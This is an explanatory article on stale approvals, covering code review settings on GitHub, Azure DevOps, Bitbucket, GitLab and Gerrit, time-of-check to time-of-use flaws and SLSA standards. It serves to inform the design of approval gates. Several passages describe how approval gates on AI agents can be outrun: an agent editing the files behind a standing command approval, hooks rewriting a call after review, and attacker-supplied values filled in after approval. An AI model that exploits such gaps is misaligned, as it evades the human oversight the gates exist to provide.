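# Stale human approvals: what happens when code or an agent's action changes after review

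## What an approval covers and how it becomes stale

In software work, an approval is a reviewer's recorded decision that a particular change or action may go ahead. Programmers approve each other's code before it enters a shared project. People who work with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages, approve some of those actions before they happen. An approval gate stops the process until the required approvals exist. An approval becomes stale if the approved change or action, or something it depends on, changes after the reviewer's decision but before the change or action takes effect. Unless something cancels the stale approval, it still opens the gate, even though the reviewer never judged what now goes through.

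### A code change approved on Monday and merged on Wednesday

Most software projects keep their files in Git, a program that stores a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. Git's glossary lists "revision" as a synonym for commit. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a string of usually 40 characters that it computes from the commit's contents, so editing a commit produces a new commit with a new hash. A branch is a name that points to the latest commit in one line of development, and it moves forward whenever someone adds another commit.

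A programmer who wants to change a shared project usually works on a separate branch and then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. (GitHub is a website where teams store Git projects and review changes.) Suppose an online shop requires two signatures on every refund, and a programmer opens a pull request that drops the second signature for refunds of up to 50 euros. A colleague reads it on Monday and approves it. On Tuesday a manager asks for a higher limit, and the programmer adds a commit that raises it to 500 euros. On Wednesday somebody sees the approval and merges the branch. The shop now pays refunds of up to 500 euros on one signature, although no reviewer agreed to that limit.

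The colleague read a diff on Monday, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes relative to a starting version. For a pull request, the starting version is the merge base, the closest common ancestor of the programmer's branch and the branch that will receive the change. GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* explains that a comparison with the newest state of the main branch would shift every time that branch moved, even if the programmer had changed nothing, whereas a comparison with the merge base shows only what the pull request introduces. The diff therefore leaves out whatever other people have added to the main branch since the merge base. GitHub separately keeps a simulated merge, which represents the project as it would look if the merge happened now, and updates it whenever either branch changes. The result of merging can therefore change while the diff on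 the reviewer's screen stays the same.

Conversely, a commit's hash can change even when the lines it adds and removes stay the same. This happens when a programmer rebases a branch to catch up with the main branch. Git takes the diff from each commit on the programmer's branch and applies those diffs in order on top of the main branch's newest commit. The guide to rebasing on Git's website describes the resulting commits as "similar but different". A commit's record includes its parent (the commit before it), so a replayed commit gets a new hash. Git can also compute a checksum from the changed lines alone, called the patch-id, and use it to recognise the same change on both sides of a rebase. Comparing hashes therefore makes the rebased commit look new, while comparing patch-ids can show that it makes the same change the reviewer approved. A good part of the disagreement about stale approvals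 starts from that discrepancy.

### An agent's command approved and then run

The unit of review for an agent is the tool call, which is one action the agent asks its software to perform, together with its arguments. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a requested call passes through a series of checks before it runs, and any of them can decide whether it runs. If none does, the person at the keyboard may see a permission prompt. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), shows the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`, and asks whether to proceed. The person can answer yes or no, switch to a mode with fewer questions, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *".

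A plain yes covers one run, which normally follows at once. Answering "don't ask again" creates a standing approval, which the software stores so that later matching actions run without asking again. Claude Code saves this approval as a rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the same project. An action may therefore run weeks or months after the person approved it.

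Even the plain yes covers less than it seems to. `npm test` runs whatever command the project has listed under the name "test" in one of its own files, so a person who has seen the prompt has seen the task's name but not its content. The reviewer can also be a second AI model, which reviews actions in the user's place in what Anthropic calls auto mode. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in that mode by default.

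### Time of check and time of use

Security researchers described the general form of this problem decades before pull requests existed. They call it a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw (TOCTOU, or TOCTTOU in older papers). For the term, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) cites a 1974 article by W. S. McPhee on the integrity of an IBM operating system. The standard treatment, *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996), defines the flaw as a program checking that an object has some characteristic and then acting as if that were still true when it no longer is.

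Their main example concerns file permissions on Unix, a family of operating systems. Some Unix programs run with full administrator rights even when an ordinary user starts them. When such a program saves data to a file the user has named, it should write only where that user has permission to write. The program therefore uses the file's name twice, first to check whether the user may write to the file and then, if so, to open it. If the name comes to refer to a different file between these two requests to the system, the program has checked one file and writes to another, with administrator rights. The system function for the check, `access`, dates from 1979, and according to Dean and Hu it appears to have been meant for exactly this use.

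Bishop and Dilger identify two conditions that must both hold before anyone can exploit the flaw. There must be an interval between two operations, the later relying on the earlier, and someone outside the program must be able to use that interval to invalidate what the earlier operation established. A file in a folder that no untrusted user can alter meets only the first condition, so it is safe. The same test applies to approvals. An approved pull request that waits two days to be merged meets the first condition, and whether the wait matters depends on who can add commits to the branch in the meantime.

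One classical remedy removes the interval between check and use by making them a single indivisible step. Dean and Hu suggest a new option for the system's `open` function that would apply the ordinary user's permissions as the system opens the file. They also prove that no sequence of checks is reliable without such a combined step. Their proof assumes that the program can check permission only by the file's name, that no single operation both checks the file and opens it, and that the attacker can always act between operations. The attacker can then present a permitted file at every check and substitute a forbidden one before every use, so additional checks never reveal the switch.

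The other remedy is to refer to the object directly instead of by name. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a direct reference to that file that no other program can redirect. If the program uses the descriptor for both its check and its later operations, they all apply to the same file. With a path name they might not, because the system looks up the name each time the program uses it, and another program may have redirected it since the last lookup.

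A third option, checking more often, has a poor record. Dean and Hu proposed checking and opening the file several times and comparing the results, so that an attacker would have to win several races in a row. When they tested a single check without repetition, attacks succeeded 14 times in a million on one single-processor system, but 117,573 times in a million on a machine with two processors. With even one repetition, they saw no successful attack on these ordinary set-ups. A year later, in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated the repeated check with very high probability, and also defeated a stronger randomised version. They concluded that privileged programs must never use `access`.

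Both remedies also work for approvals. A branch is like a path name because it may point to a different commit tomorrow. A commit hash is like a file descriptor, but stricter, because the contents of an open file may still change and those of a commit cannot. An approval that names a commit hash therefore fixes what was approved, provided that the merge uses that commit and does not look up the branch again. For approvals, the indivisible step is a single operation that compares the current hash with the approved one and merges if they match. Security researchers have begun to analyze agents this way too, starting with *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025).

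The analogy is imperfect because the Unix literature assumes an attacker who races the program, whereas an approval can go stale without one. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied systems that adjust themselves while running, such as sensor networks, where an AI model may have to approve each adjustment. The system keeps changing while the approver deliberates. To separate the effect of delay from the approver's mistakes, they replayed recorded runs of five simulated systems and judged the adjustments with a fixed rule. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the adjustments that were acceptable when checked were unacceptable eight simulation steps later, without any tampering.

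### What can change after the decision

The refund example is the plainest case, in which the approved item itself changes. The reviewer accepted 50 euros and the shop got 500. An agent's action can change less visibly, because software often rebuilds it between approval and execution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, trace the usual path: the agent proposes an operation, the application decides whether to send it on, a connector translates it into a database command or a request to an online service, and the receiving system carries it out. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) defines a failure that can occur on such a path. The approval is still valid, and the details attached to the action, such as its status and the tool it names, still match the ones the reviewer saw. But one of the steps has filled in an important value from information that arrived after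 the review and that an attacker controls, and the action that runs is outside what the reviewer allowed. The paper contrasts software that reads such a value again at execution time with software that keeps an unchangeable copy of what it checked, which is the file-descriptor remedy in a new setting. Claude Code has a safeguard for a related case. Users can install small scripts, called hooks, that run before a tool call and may rewrite its input. If a hook does so after the reviewing model on Anthropic's server has judged the call, Claude Code can deny the action because no verdict exists for the new input.

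An approval can also go stale when the approved item stays the same but something it refers to changes. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, gives the example of a deployment file, a short list of commands that puts a new version of a service into operation. One of the commands creates the cloud resources described in a set of other files. After a reviewer approves the deployment file, someone edits one of those other files so that the service may write to a storage area it could previously only read. Suppose the gate binds the approval to the deployment file's exact content using a digest, a short fingerprint that is computed from the content and in practice changes whenever the content does. The digest still matches, so the gate allows the deployment, and the service receives a permission that nobody approved.

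Such edits are common in ordinary work. In the histories of 20 public projects, Hossen found 542 commits that changed a file read by the approved operation, and 296 of them (54.6%) did not change the approved file. One project supplied 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%, so the exact figure depends heavily on the sample. Even a much smaller share would make checking only the approved file unreliable.

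For an agent, the counterpart is the standing approval for `npm test`. Hossen notes that standing approvals in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex, a similar coding agent, match the text of a command and don't depend on the contents of any file. The approval for `npm test` therefore still applies after somebody rewrites the tests or the line that determines which program the command starts. The agent may well make these changes itself, since its job is to edit the project.

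In other cases the item and everything it refers to stay the same, but the surrounding state changes. Suppose the reviewer of the original 50-euro pull request agreed to drop the second signature because only the shop's support staff could open the refund page. While the pull request waits, another team merges a change that opens the page to customers. The two changes touch different files, so Git reports no conflict, and the diff looks the same as it did on Monday. Each change was reasonable when its reviewer approved it, but once both are merged, customers can grant themselves refunds of up to 50 euros.

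In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an application approves an agent's request to mark invoice 4711 as paid, and the company then puts the vendor on a blocklist before the update runs. The request still has the same target, values and sender, but a precondition no longer holds. A precondition is a condition on the state of the world that must still be true when an approved action runs, and the request doesn't record it. A commit hash or an unchangeable copy of the request wouldn't help, because both preserve only the approved item, and the vendor's status isn't part of it.

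There is no sharp boundary between a program's references and its surroundings, because a program depends in some way on nearly everything around it. Hossen sets a workable boundary by counting only the project files that an operation is configured to read, which an auditor can list by following one reference to the next. Hossen leaves the state of the cloud service, outside software packages and stored passwords to other controls.

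People who design and use approval gates hold three views on when an approval should lapse. The first is that any change should cancel it, because the reviewer judged one exact version. The dismissal settings of code-hosting sites can do this automatically. The second is that it should lapse only when the content the reviewer read has changed, so it remains in force after a rebase that leaves the diff the same. The third is that no later change should cancel it, because the reviewer was expressing lasting trust in an author, a folder or a kind of command.

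## The view that any change should cancel an approval

On the first view, a reviewer can honestly vouch only for the lines they read, so their approval gives the next person no reason to think a later commit is sound. If a colleague approves a refund limit of 50 euros and the limit then rises to 500, cancelling the approval keeps the record from showing that they accepted 500, without overruling their decision about 50.

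Many teams require approvals because they want at least two people to agree to every change. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for protecting software against tampering on its way from its authors to its users. SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* explains that an organisation's intent is hard to define, so the specification uses the approval of two authorised people as an approximation. If the second person approved an earlier version, only the author has agreed to the final one, and the two-person requirement has been dropped without anyone deciding to drop it.

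Cancelling an approval on any change avoids having to judge which changes are trivial, because software can check whether two versions are identical. Even if most late changes are trivial, it is hard to tell which ones are. Raising the refund limit from 50 to 500 adds one character, whereas renaming a function may touch hundreds of lines without changing what the program does. A rule that exempted harmless changes would still require somebody to read each change to decide whether it was harmless. Exceptions by file type are also unreliable. SLSA describes a project that requires two-person review for everything except files ending in `.md`, the usual ending for documentation. It points out that a harmful program can have that ending too, and recommends dropping the exception.

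Some teams agreed to follow this rule before they had software enforce it. In October 2018, Martin Pitt told the other developers of Cockpit, a web interface for managing Linux servers, that GitHub would from then on dismiss approvals on their main branch whenever someone pushed (uploaded) new commits. Pitt wrote that the developers had already agreed to work this way and that the setting would formalise it (Pitt, 2018).

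### GitHub's two rules

GitHub enforces approvals through branch protection, a set of rules that an administrator applies to an important branch, such as the main one. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a rule can require that collaborators change the branch only through a pull request with a certain number of approvals from people with write access, meaning permission to add commits to the project. Under this requirement alone, an approval given on Monday still counts on Wednesday, whatever the author has pushed in between. Two optional settings address this.

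The older setting is called "Dismiss stale pull request approvals when new commits are pushed". It was in use by April 2017, when GitHub's *Protected Branches API* (2017) let programs switch it on and off. GitHub records the diff when a reviewer approves it. If the diff later differs from the recorded one, GitHub dismisses the approval, and nobody can merge the pull request until someone, not necessarily the first reviewer, approves it again. Despite the setting's name, a new commit that leaves the diff unchanged does not cancel the approval, so even GitHub's strict option is partly consistent with the second view.

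GitHub announced the other setting in October 2022. It requires the most recent push to be approved by someone other than the person who pushed it. Houwing, in *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy*, traces it to security research on reviewers who use their position to get their own code through.

The newer setting covers a case that dismissing stale approvals misses. Suppose that the online shop's project requires one approval and dismisses stale ones. Anna opens the 50-euro pull request, and Ben approves it. Ben then spots a mistake in Anna's code and uses his write access to correct it on her branch. He also raises the limit to 500 euros, which he believes the support staff want. The diff has changed, so GitHub dismisses Ben's approval, and he approves the pull request again. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but this one is Anna's,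 so Ben's approval counts and the branch can be merged.

Dismissal has worked as designed here. The approval on record covers the current content, but it comes from Ben, who wrote that content. With the 2022 setting on, his approval would not be enough, because he pushed last. Clara, the third member of the team, would have to read the change and approve it.

The newer setting can't replace the older one, though. Suppose the project requires two approvals and uses only the 2022 setting. Ben and Clara approve the 50-euro version on Monday, and Anna pushes the 500-euro version on Tuesday. Clara reads it and approves again. Ben's approval from Monday still counts, so the pull request has its two approvals although only one reviewer has seen the new limit. GitHub describes the setting as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, where dismissing every approval would be a burden.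 It says dismissal is safer for teams that worry about "hijacked" pull requests, in which someone adds unapproved content after approval.

When a team uses both settings, each approval applies only to the content that was reviewed, and the last person to change that content cannot be the only one to approve it. This has small drawbacks. As Houwing notes, a reviewer who applies a few suggestions to the code can no longer approve and merge it without finding another person, and a team of two may have nobody to ask.

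### The changes of June 2023

Both settings depended on changes reaching the main branch by the expected route. GitHub (2023) simultaneously fixed three cases where that might not happen, and warned users that some of their existing approvals might disappear as a result.

One gap involved merges that people made by hand. Merging two branches usually produces a merge commit, whose parents are the latest commits on each branch. GitHub normally creates this commit, but a programmer can also create it on their own computer and push it to the protected branch. GitHub used to accept such a commit as long as it had the right parents. But Git allows a merge commit's contents to differ from the combination of its parents, and people often have to edit them, for instance when both branches changed the same line. A hand-made merge of an approved branch could therefore contain something no reviewer had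 seen. GitHub now accepts a hand-made merge only if its contents exactly match the merge that GitHub generates for the same pull request. This check applies on branches that use dismissal, the most-recent-push rule or both.

The second change concerned the merge base, the starting point of the diff. If it moves, the diff can change without anybody pushing to the pull request's branch. Suppose Anna builds her refund change on top of a colleague's unfinished branch, which lets every employee issue refunds. She first opens a pull request into that branch, so the diff contains only her own lines, and Ben approves them. Then she points the pull request at the main branch instead. The merge base moves back to where the colleague's work began, so the diff now includes the colleague's lines too, even though Anna's latest commit still has the same hash.

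Under GitHub's earlier documentation, of which DagsHub keeps a copy, an approval was dismissed when someone pushed a commit that modified code. That rule did not cover a change to the merge base. Since June 2023, an approval also becomes stale if the merge base changes after the review. GitHub then cancels the approval if dismissal is on, or requires a new one if every push needs a second contributor's review. In most cases, it keeps the approval if the new merge base introduces no new changes.

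The merge-base case also shows that a commit hash alone doesn't identify the change a reviewer approved. The hash fixes the contents of the files, but a change is the difference between two versions, so identifying it also requires a record of the earlier version.

The last gap was that GitHub used to add up approvals from separate pull requests that proposed the same commit for the same branch. If the rule required two approvals and each pull request had one, the change could be merged although neither pull request had met the requirement. An approval now counts only towards the pull request on which the reviewer gave it, but objections still carry across. According to GitHub's current documentation, an approved pull request cannot be merged while another open one that points to the same commit has a pending or negative review. This asymmetry makes sense on the strict view, because a mistaken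 approval lets code through, while a mistaken objection causes a delay that somebody with write access can end.

### Merging only the expected commit

Even with these repairs, someone may push to the branch between the decision to merge and the merge itself. If the project doesn't dismiss stale approvals, the server may then merge a commit that the person or program requesting the merge never checked.

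The GitHub and GitLab APIs close this time-of-check to time-of-use gap by letting the caller specify the expected commit hash at the tip of the branch when requesting a merge. If the branch has moved, the server returns an error and merges nothing. GitHub's command-line tool offers the same check as an option.

The protection enforces the review only if the caller sends the hash of the approved commit, which GitHub stores with each review. If a program instead fetches the branch's current hash just before merging and sends that, the comparison shows only that nothing changed between the two requests. The hash field is also optional, and GitHub skips the comparison if a request omits it.

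Automatic merging makes the server's own rules more important. Both GitHub and Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting and reviewing code, let a programmer set a pull request to merge as soon as it meets all requirements. That may happen at night or during a holiday, when nobody is looking at the page to catch a problem the rules miss.

### The same choice in Azure DevOps and Bitbucket

Azure DevOps offers finer choices than GitHub. Microsoft lists four rules a team can set for new pushes to a pull request. The mildest requires at least one approval on the last iteration, Microsoft's word for the state of the pull request after a push. The next requires at least one approval on every iteration. The other two remove existing votes, either approvals alone or all votes, including those to wait or reject. A separate option stops the most recent pusher's vote from counting. Without it, anyone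 who can push to the branch can both add commits and vote on them.

The "every iteration" option covers a case that the wording of GitHub's most-recent-push rule allows. Suppose Ben pushes the 500-euro limit to Anna's branch, and Anna then pushes a spelling correction. Because Anna pushed last, an approval from Ben comes from "someone other than the pusher", even though he wrote the commit containing the limit. Under Microsoft's option, Ben's approval doesn't count for an earlier unapproved iteration that he pushed himself, and another user has to approve the latest one. Microsoft added this option to the self-hosted edition of Azure DevOps in version 2022.1.

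On Bitbucket, Atlassian's code-hosting site, teams need the Premium plan to reset approvals when someone modifies the branch, according to Atlassian's *Suggest or require checks before a merge*. Premium also includes an option to keep approvals when the diff stays the same, and the ability to block a merge. On cheaper plans, Bitbucket warns people that a requirement is unmet, but they can merge anyway. Teams that run Bitbucket on their own servers can install a free add-on from the Atlassian Marketplace, *Auto Unapprove for Bitbucket Data Center*, which removes all approvals when the diff changes and has 2,253 installations.

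The three services also differ in how they treat a reviewer's objection after a push, as the table shows.

| | GitHub | Azure DevOps | Bitbucket Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling approvals after a change | Optional | Optional | Optional, Premium only |
| Approval by the last person to push | Optional rule requires somebody else's approval | Counts unless the team excludes it | No rule among the documented checks; the author's own approval never counts |
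| Objections after a change | Stay until the reviewer approves or someone dismisses them | Stay unless the team chooses to reset all votes | Can lapse automatically, on any plan |
| Who can merge regardless | Administrators and people with a bypass role, by default | People with a bypass permission | Anyone who can merge, without Premium |

On Bitbucket's cheaper plans, a push can clear a reviewer's request for changes but can't clear an approval. A supporter of the strict view would want a push to clear the approval and leave the request for changes in place. The new content may well have answered the objection, but until the reviewer confirms this, the safe assumption is that the objection still stands and the approval no longer applies.

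### What the security standards ask for

Published standards have moved towards the strict view, although slowly and with reservations. The early version of SLSA described the danger that an author could modify a good change after a peer had approved it but before it was merged. It named dismissing stale approvals as the remedy but did not require it, judging that the lost productivity would outweigh the gain in security because review was already too burdensome for most projects. It left open the possibility of requiring dismissal once better tools had made review easier. The draft of version 1.1 still contained the same note.

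The position changed with version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025. This version added a Source Track, which has four levels for how a project manages its code. The first level requires a version control system such as Git, the second requires a reliable history, and the third requires technical enforcement of the project's own rules. Only the fourth and highest level requires two trusted people to review and agree to every change on a protected branch. According to SLSA's *Source*, they must agree to "the final revision submitted", and if someone makes further changes during the review, "those changes MUST be reviewed as well".

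The wording requires a review of the additional changes, but it doesn't say that every earlier approval must lapse or that every earlier reviewer must review again. SLSA's description of the threat is inconsistent on this point. Its stated mitigation is that the system invalidates approvals whenever the proposal changes, which matches GitHub's dismissal setting. Its solution to the worked example is to require review of the most recent revision, which is closer to GitHub's 2022 setting. A project could plausibly claim the fourth level with either setting.

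SLSA includes the full strict rule only as an optional control, "Review Every Single Revision", for projects with the very highest security needs. If anyone modifies a proposal after expert approval, the system must revoke all approvals, and every required reviewer must approve again. The same people may approve the new version.

The fourth level also limits an approval to one context, such as a particular project and branch, so moving approved content elsewhere requires a new review. GitHub's 2023 repairs also reflect this condition. In SLSA's example, someone gets a change approved in a private copy of a project, by a colleague whom the original project doesn't trust, and then offers the same change to the original. Each project may define "context" for itself, and SLSA allows routine automatic merges such as the creation of a release branch.

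The strict rule is also hard to apply in very busy projects. If a team merges 60 changes an hour, a reviewer has about a minute to read the exact final state before the main branch changes again. SLSA therefore describes merge trains, in which approved changes collect on a separate branch that is later merged into the main one as a whole. No reviewer could have approved the resulting revision beforehand, and SLSA acknowledges that this will appear to violate any policy of approval before submission. Instead of a second review, it calls for the system to certify that the result is exactly what applying the approved changes in order produces. This is a substantial concession, because people then approve only the individual changes and the check on their combination is automated.

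The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that also hosts SLSA, recommends the GitHub setting that dismisses approvals when new code is pushed. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* gives two reasons: buggy code may slip in after approval, and an attacker may add dangerous code just before the merge. But it rates leaving the setting off as a low-severity problem. OpenSSF's Scorecard, a program that grades open-source projects on their security habits, also checks for this setting when it assesses branch protection.

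The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, recommends in its software supply chain guidance that projects dismiss earlier approvals when somebody updates a proposed change. Vendors have turned such advice into automated checks. One of them, Spectral's *Ensure previous approvals are dismissed when updates are introduced to a code*, rates the risk as medium. The standards agree far more on dismissing old approvals than on how urgent it is. One gives the issue a low rating, another a medium one, and SLSA places the requirement at its highest level.

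### What the rule leaves uncovered

By default, GitHub's branch protection rules don't apply to a project's administrators or to people whose role lets them bypass the rules. Turning on the setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" applies the rules to them too. Azure DevOps has two separate bypass permissions, one for completing a pull request that breaks the rules and one for pushing straight to the protected branch. The service still evaluates every rule for people with either permission, but the result is only advisory.

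Applying the rule to administrators doesn't stop them from getting around it, since they can usually change it. An administrator could remove the requirement, push a change and then restore the requirement. The early version of SLSA recorded that GitHub had no solution for this. Later text from SLSA recommends setting the rule for the whole organisation, where a single project's administrator can't change it. A smaller group of people could still get around the rule in the same way, but they are presumably easier to watch.

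More often, the rule isn't turned on at all. Dismissing approvals is optional on all three services. Microsoft's sample command for setting up a review policy creates one that requires two approvals, lets the author's own approval count as one of them, and leaves approvals in place after a push. If a team copies the sample, an author needs only one other person's approval, which then also covers whatever the author pushes later.

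Teams also lose the setting without noticing. When a team moves a project from its own Bitbucket server to Bitbucket Cloud, the branch restrictions don't transfer, and Atlassian's *Merge checks comparison between Bitbucket server vs Bitbucket cloud* says to set them up again by hand. In Microsoft's *Optimizing Git policy management at scale* (2026), the engineer Azat Galiev gives this setting as the example of an easy mistake, writing that people misconfigure what happens when someone pushes follow-up changes to an approved pull request. Galiev adds that even correct settings drift over time if people manage them by hand. Microsoft, which has hundreds of thousands of projects, runs a separate service that compares each project's rules with a target and corrects them, but few organisations have anything like it.

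Many teams leave merging to an outside tool, whose conditions may differ from GitHub's. Mergify's *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (June 2026) announced that its merge tool would automatically add a condition matching GitHub's most-recent-push rule wherever a project uses that rule. GitHub had introduced the rule more than three and a half years earlier.

The diff can also omit part of what gets merged. If one commit adds a line and a later commit removes it, the line doesn't appear in the diff. An ordinary merge still brings both commits into the main branch's history, where anyone with a copy of the project can retrieve the intermediate version. No reviewer approved that version, and dismissing stale approvals doesn't help, because the approval still matches the diff. SLSA describes fixing this by squashing the change, so that the system turns the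 reviewed diff into a single new commit and leaves the intermediate ones out of the protected history.

Finally, a gate counts approvals but doesn't check whether anyone read the code. After a dismissal, a reviewer who has already been through the pull request can approve it again in a second. SLSA lists blind approval among the threats it doesn't address. Services can make the second reading easier, but their practice in this area lags behind the rule that changes cancel approvals. One of SLSA's optional controls is to show reviewers a full comparison between the new revision and the one they reviewed before, so that they can go straight to what is new. On Bitbucket, some reviewers may not learn that they need to review again. *Reminder button to notify Pull Request approvers when the source branch changes*, an entry in Atlassian's public issue tracker, reports that Bitbucket resets all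 approvals after a change without telling the people who gave them.

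## The view that an approval should survive changes that leave the diff the same

On this view, an approval should last as long as the diff stays the same. A reviewer who approves a pull request has judged the lines it adds and removes, and perhaps the message that describes them. A rebase gives the commits new hashes but can leave the lines and the message unchanged. If a gate cancels the approval anyway, the reviewer may return to the same lines they already accepted. They have nothing new to judge, so their second approval adds no information.

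Repeated reviews matter because many teams routinely rebase approved work. GitLab, a code-hosting site, can rebase a branch automatically just before merging it, an option that became generally available in version 19.2 (*Make automatic rebase before merge generally available*). Programmers who split up large changes rebase even more. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests* describes a feature, still in preview, for dividing one large change into a series of small pull requests, each built on the one below. GitHub merges a stack only if its history is linear, so whenever somebody edits a lower pull request, the programmer has to rebase the ones above it. If every rebase cancelled approvals, correcting the lowest of five pull requests would require reviewers to approve the other four again, even though their diffs had not changed.

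GitLab's own developers have run into this. *Draft: feat(approvals): smarter approval resets for merge request rebases*, a proposed change to GitLab's code from March 2026, describes a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) that had all five of its approvals by 5 March. A rebase on 6 March cancelled them, and the developers didn't merge the request until 9 March, after about ten and a half hours of wasted computing time for automated checks. Four other merge requests had to wait for it. The delay included a weekend, and the proposal's author presumably picked a bad case to make the point, but nobody gained anything from the second round of approvals.

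GitHub users have a similar problem because GitHub treats an approval as stale when the merge base brings in new changes. In *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline*, Bazarova explains to users of Gearset, a tool for releasing software, that when a team approves a batch of pull requests, GitHub cancels the approvals on all the others as soon as the team merges the first.

### One commit, rebased twice

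To keep an approval through a rebase, software must be able to recognise the same change under a new hash. Three methods are in use, and a small example shows how they work.

Suppose the online shop's program counts money in cents. Its settings file contains the line `second_signature_above = 0`, so every refund needs two signatures. Anna's commit changes the 0 to 5000, which is 50 euros, and Ben approves it. Another team then merges new wording for a customer email, which is in a different file. Anna rebases her commit onto the updated main branch, which changes the commit's hash. A gate that compares hashes would cancel Ben's approval.

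GitLab compares patch-ids instead. Git computes a patch-id by hashing each file's diff, without line numbers, and adding up the results. Anna's diff still replaces 0 with 5000 between the same neighbouring lines, so its patch-id is the same. According to *Merge request approval settings*, GitLab makes this comparison at every push and by default removes approvals if the patch-id has changed, so Ben's approval stays.

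GitLab's *Use `patch-id` to identify diffs* explains why the developers chose patch IDs over an exception for rebases started from GitLab's website. When a programmer rebases on their own computer, GitLab receives only a set of new commits, so the exception would have kept approvals after a rebase on the website but cancelled them after the same rebase done locally.

Gerrit, an open-source review system that Google developed, uses a more direct test. Each proposed change in Gerrit is a single commit, and each new version of it is a patch set. When Anna uploads her rebased commit, Gerrit merges her old patch set with the new parent and compares the result with her upload. The code in Gerrit's *Add ChangeKind for trivial rebase with commit message update* requires that the merge have no conflicts and that the two versions match across the whole project. Here both versions contain the new email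 wording and the limit of 5000, so Gerrit classes the upload as a trivial rebase and copies Ben's vote to it.

The third method uses Git's range-diff command, which compares two versions of a series of commits. Git first works out which old commit corresponds to which new one. It compares the two diffs in every pair and counts the lines in the resulting "diff of diffs". That count is the pair's score. Treating a commit as newly added or deleted also has a score, and Git chooses the combination with the lowest total. It can therefore match commits that the author has reordered. Git then marks each pair as identical or altered, and it marks Anna's only commit as identical.

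Graphite, a company that makes tools for stacked pull requests, built *dismiss-stale-approvals* (2024) on this command. The program runs on GitHub whenever someone updates a pull request, and it dismisses approvals only if the diff has changed, so it also keeps Ben's approval.

Suppose that Anna also changes the limit from 5000 to 50000 during the rebase, which raises it to 500 euros. The hash changes as before, but this time the patch-id changes too, so GitLab removes Ben's approval. When Gerrit merges the old patch set with the new parent, the result still contains 5000, but Anna's upload contains 50000, so Gerrit classes the upload as rework and by default doesn't copy the vote. Range-diff marks the commit as altered, and Graphite's program dismisses the approval. Gerrit's automated tests include almost the same pair of cases. In both, the new parent has an extra, unrelated file, but the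 commit's text stays the same in one and changes slightly in the other.

### Where the methods disagree

All three methods give the right answer when the change is plainly the same or plainly different. They give different answers when something near the reviewed lines changes, or when only the message changes.

| What happens after Ben approves | Gerrit, by default | GitLab, by default | Graphite's program |
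|---|---|---|---|
| Anna rebases after a change to another file | Keeps the approval | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Anna also raises the limit to 500 euros | Cancels it | Cancels it | Cancels it |
| Anna rebases after a change two lines above hers | Keeps it if the merge has no conflict | Cancels it | Probably cancels it |
| Anna only rewords the commit message | Cancels it | Keeps it | Keeps it, if it disregards the message edits that range-diff reports |

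The case in the third row causes many of GitLab's unnecessary resets. Git normally prints three unchanged lines on either side of each change to show where it belongs. The patch-id covers both these context lines and the changed lines, so a colleague's edit two lines away gives Anna's commit a new patch-id. Bitbucket has had a similar problem. *PR resets approvals when there are no changes in the diff*, an entry in Atlassian's issue tracker, reports that approvals disappeared after a rebase even though the team had turned on the option to keep them.

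The March 2026 proposal would compute the patch-id without context lines. It would also add a check that recognises a pure rebase, which must have the same number of commits, with the same authors, dates and messages. Since anyone can copy those details onto different code, the patch-ids must match too. If the check fails with an error, GitLab would cancel the approvals.

Without line numbers or context, a patch-id doesn't record where in a file a line belongs, so it would not reflect every code change, contrary to the proposal. If an author moves an added line from one function to another, the program may behave differently while the patch-id stays the same. Gerrit's test would detect the move because it compares whole files.

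Another problem is that Git ignores spaces by default when it computes a patch-id, even though they carry meaning in some programming languages. In Python, a line's indentation decides whether it belongs to the condition above it. A gate that protects Python code should therefore use Git's "verbatim" option, which takes spaces into account.

Range-diff also has weaknesses as a gate. It ignores merge commits by default, so it leaves out anything a programmer adds by hand while merging the main branch into their own. Git's documentation also warns that the output is meant for people to read and may change between versions. Range-diff is better suited to helping someone review again, and Rust Forge's *Git rebase (range) diff* describes how the Rust programming language project uses it that way. When a rebase changes a pull request's base, GitHub's comparison fills up with unrelated changes,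 so a bot posts a link to a range-diff.

The important question is whether the new version equals the approved change applied to the new base, and Gerrit's method comes closest of the three to checking this. GitHub uses much the same test when it compares a manual merge with the one it generates itself.

### Approvals that cover part of a change

The last row of the table reflects a disagreement about what a reviewer approves. GitLab counts only the diff, while Gerrit also counts the commit message, where later readers will look for the reason behind a change. If Anna's message says that the finance department agreed to the new limit, and she later deletes that sentence, Ben might well want to know.

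Gerrit can make such distinctions because people and test programs vote on each patch set under separate labels. Each label has a copy condition, which determines which votes Gerrit copies to the next patch set. Under the Code-Review label, people vote from -2 to +2, and a change needs at least one +2 and no -2 before anyone can merge it. Under the Verified label, a test program usually records whether the code compiles and passes its tests.

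Gerrit's *Review Labels* lists different defaults for two kinds of vote. A Code-Review vote survives a trivial rebase but lapses when the author rewords the commit message, while a Verified vote lapses after a rebase but survives a new message. This makes sense because a reviewer reads the change and its description, and a trivial rebase alters neither. A test runs the whole program, which changes with a rebase but not with a new message.

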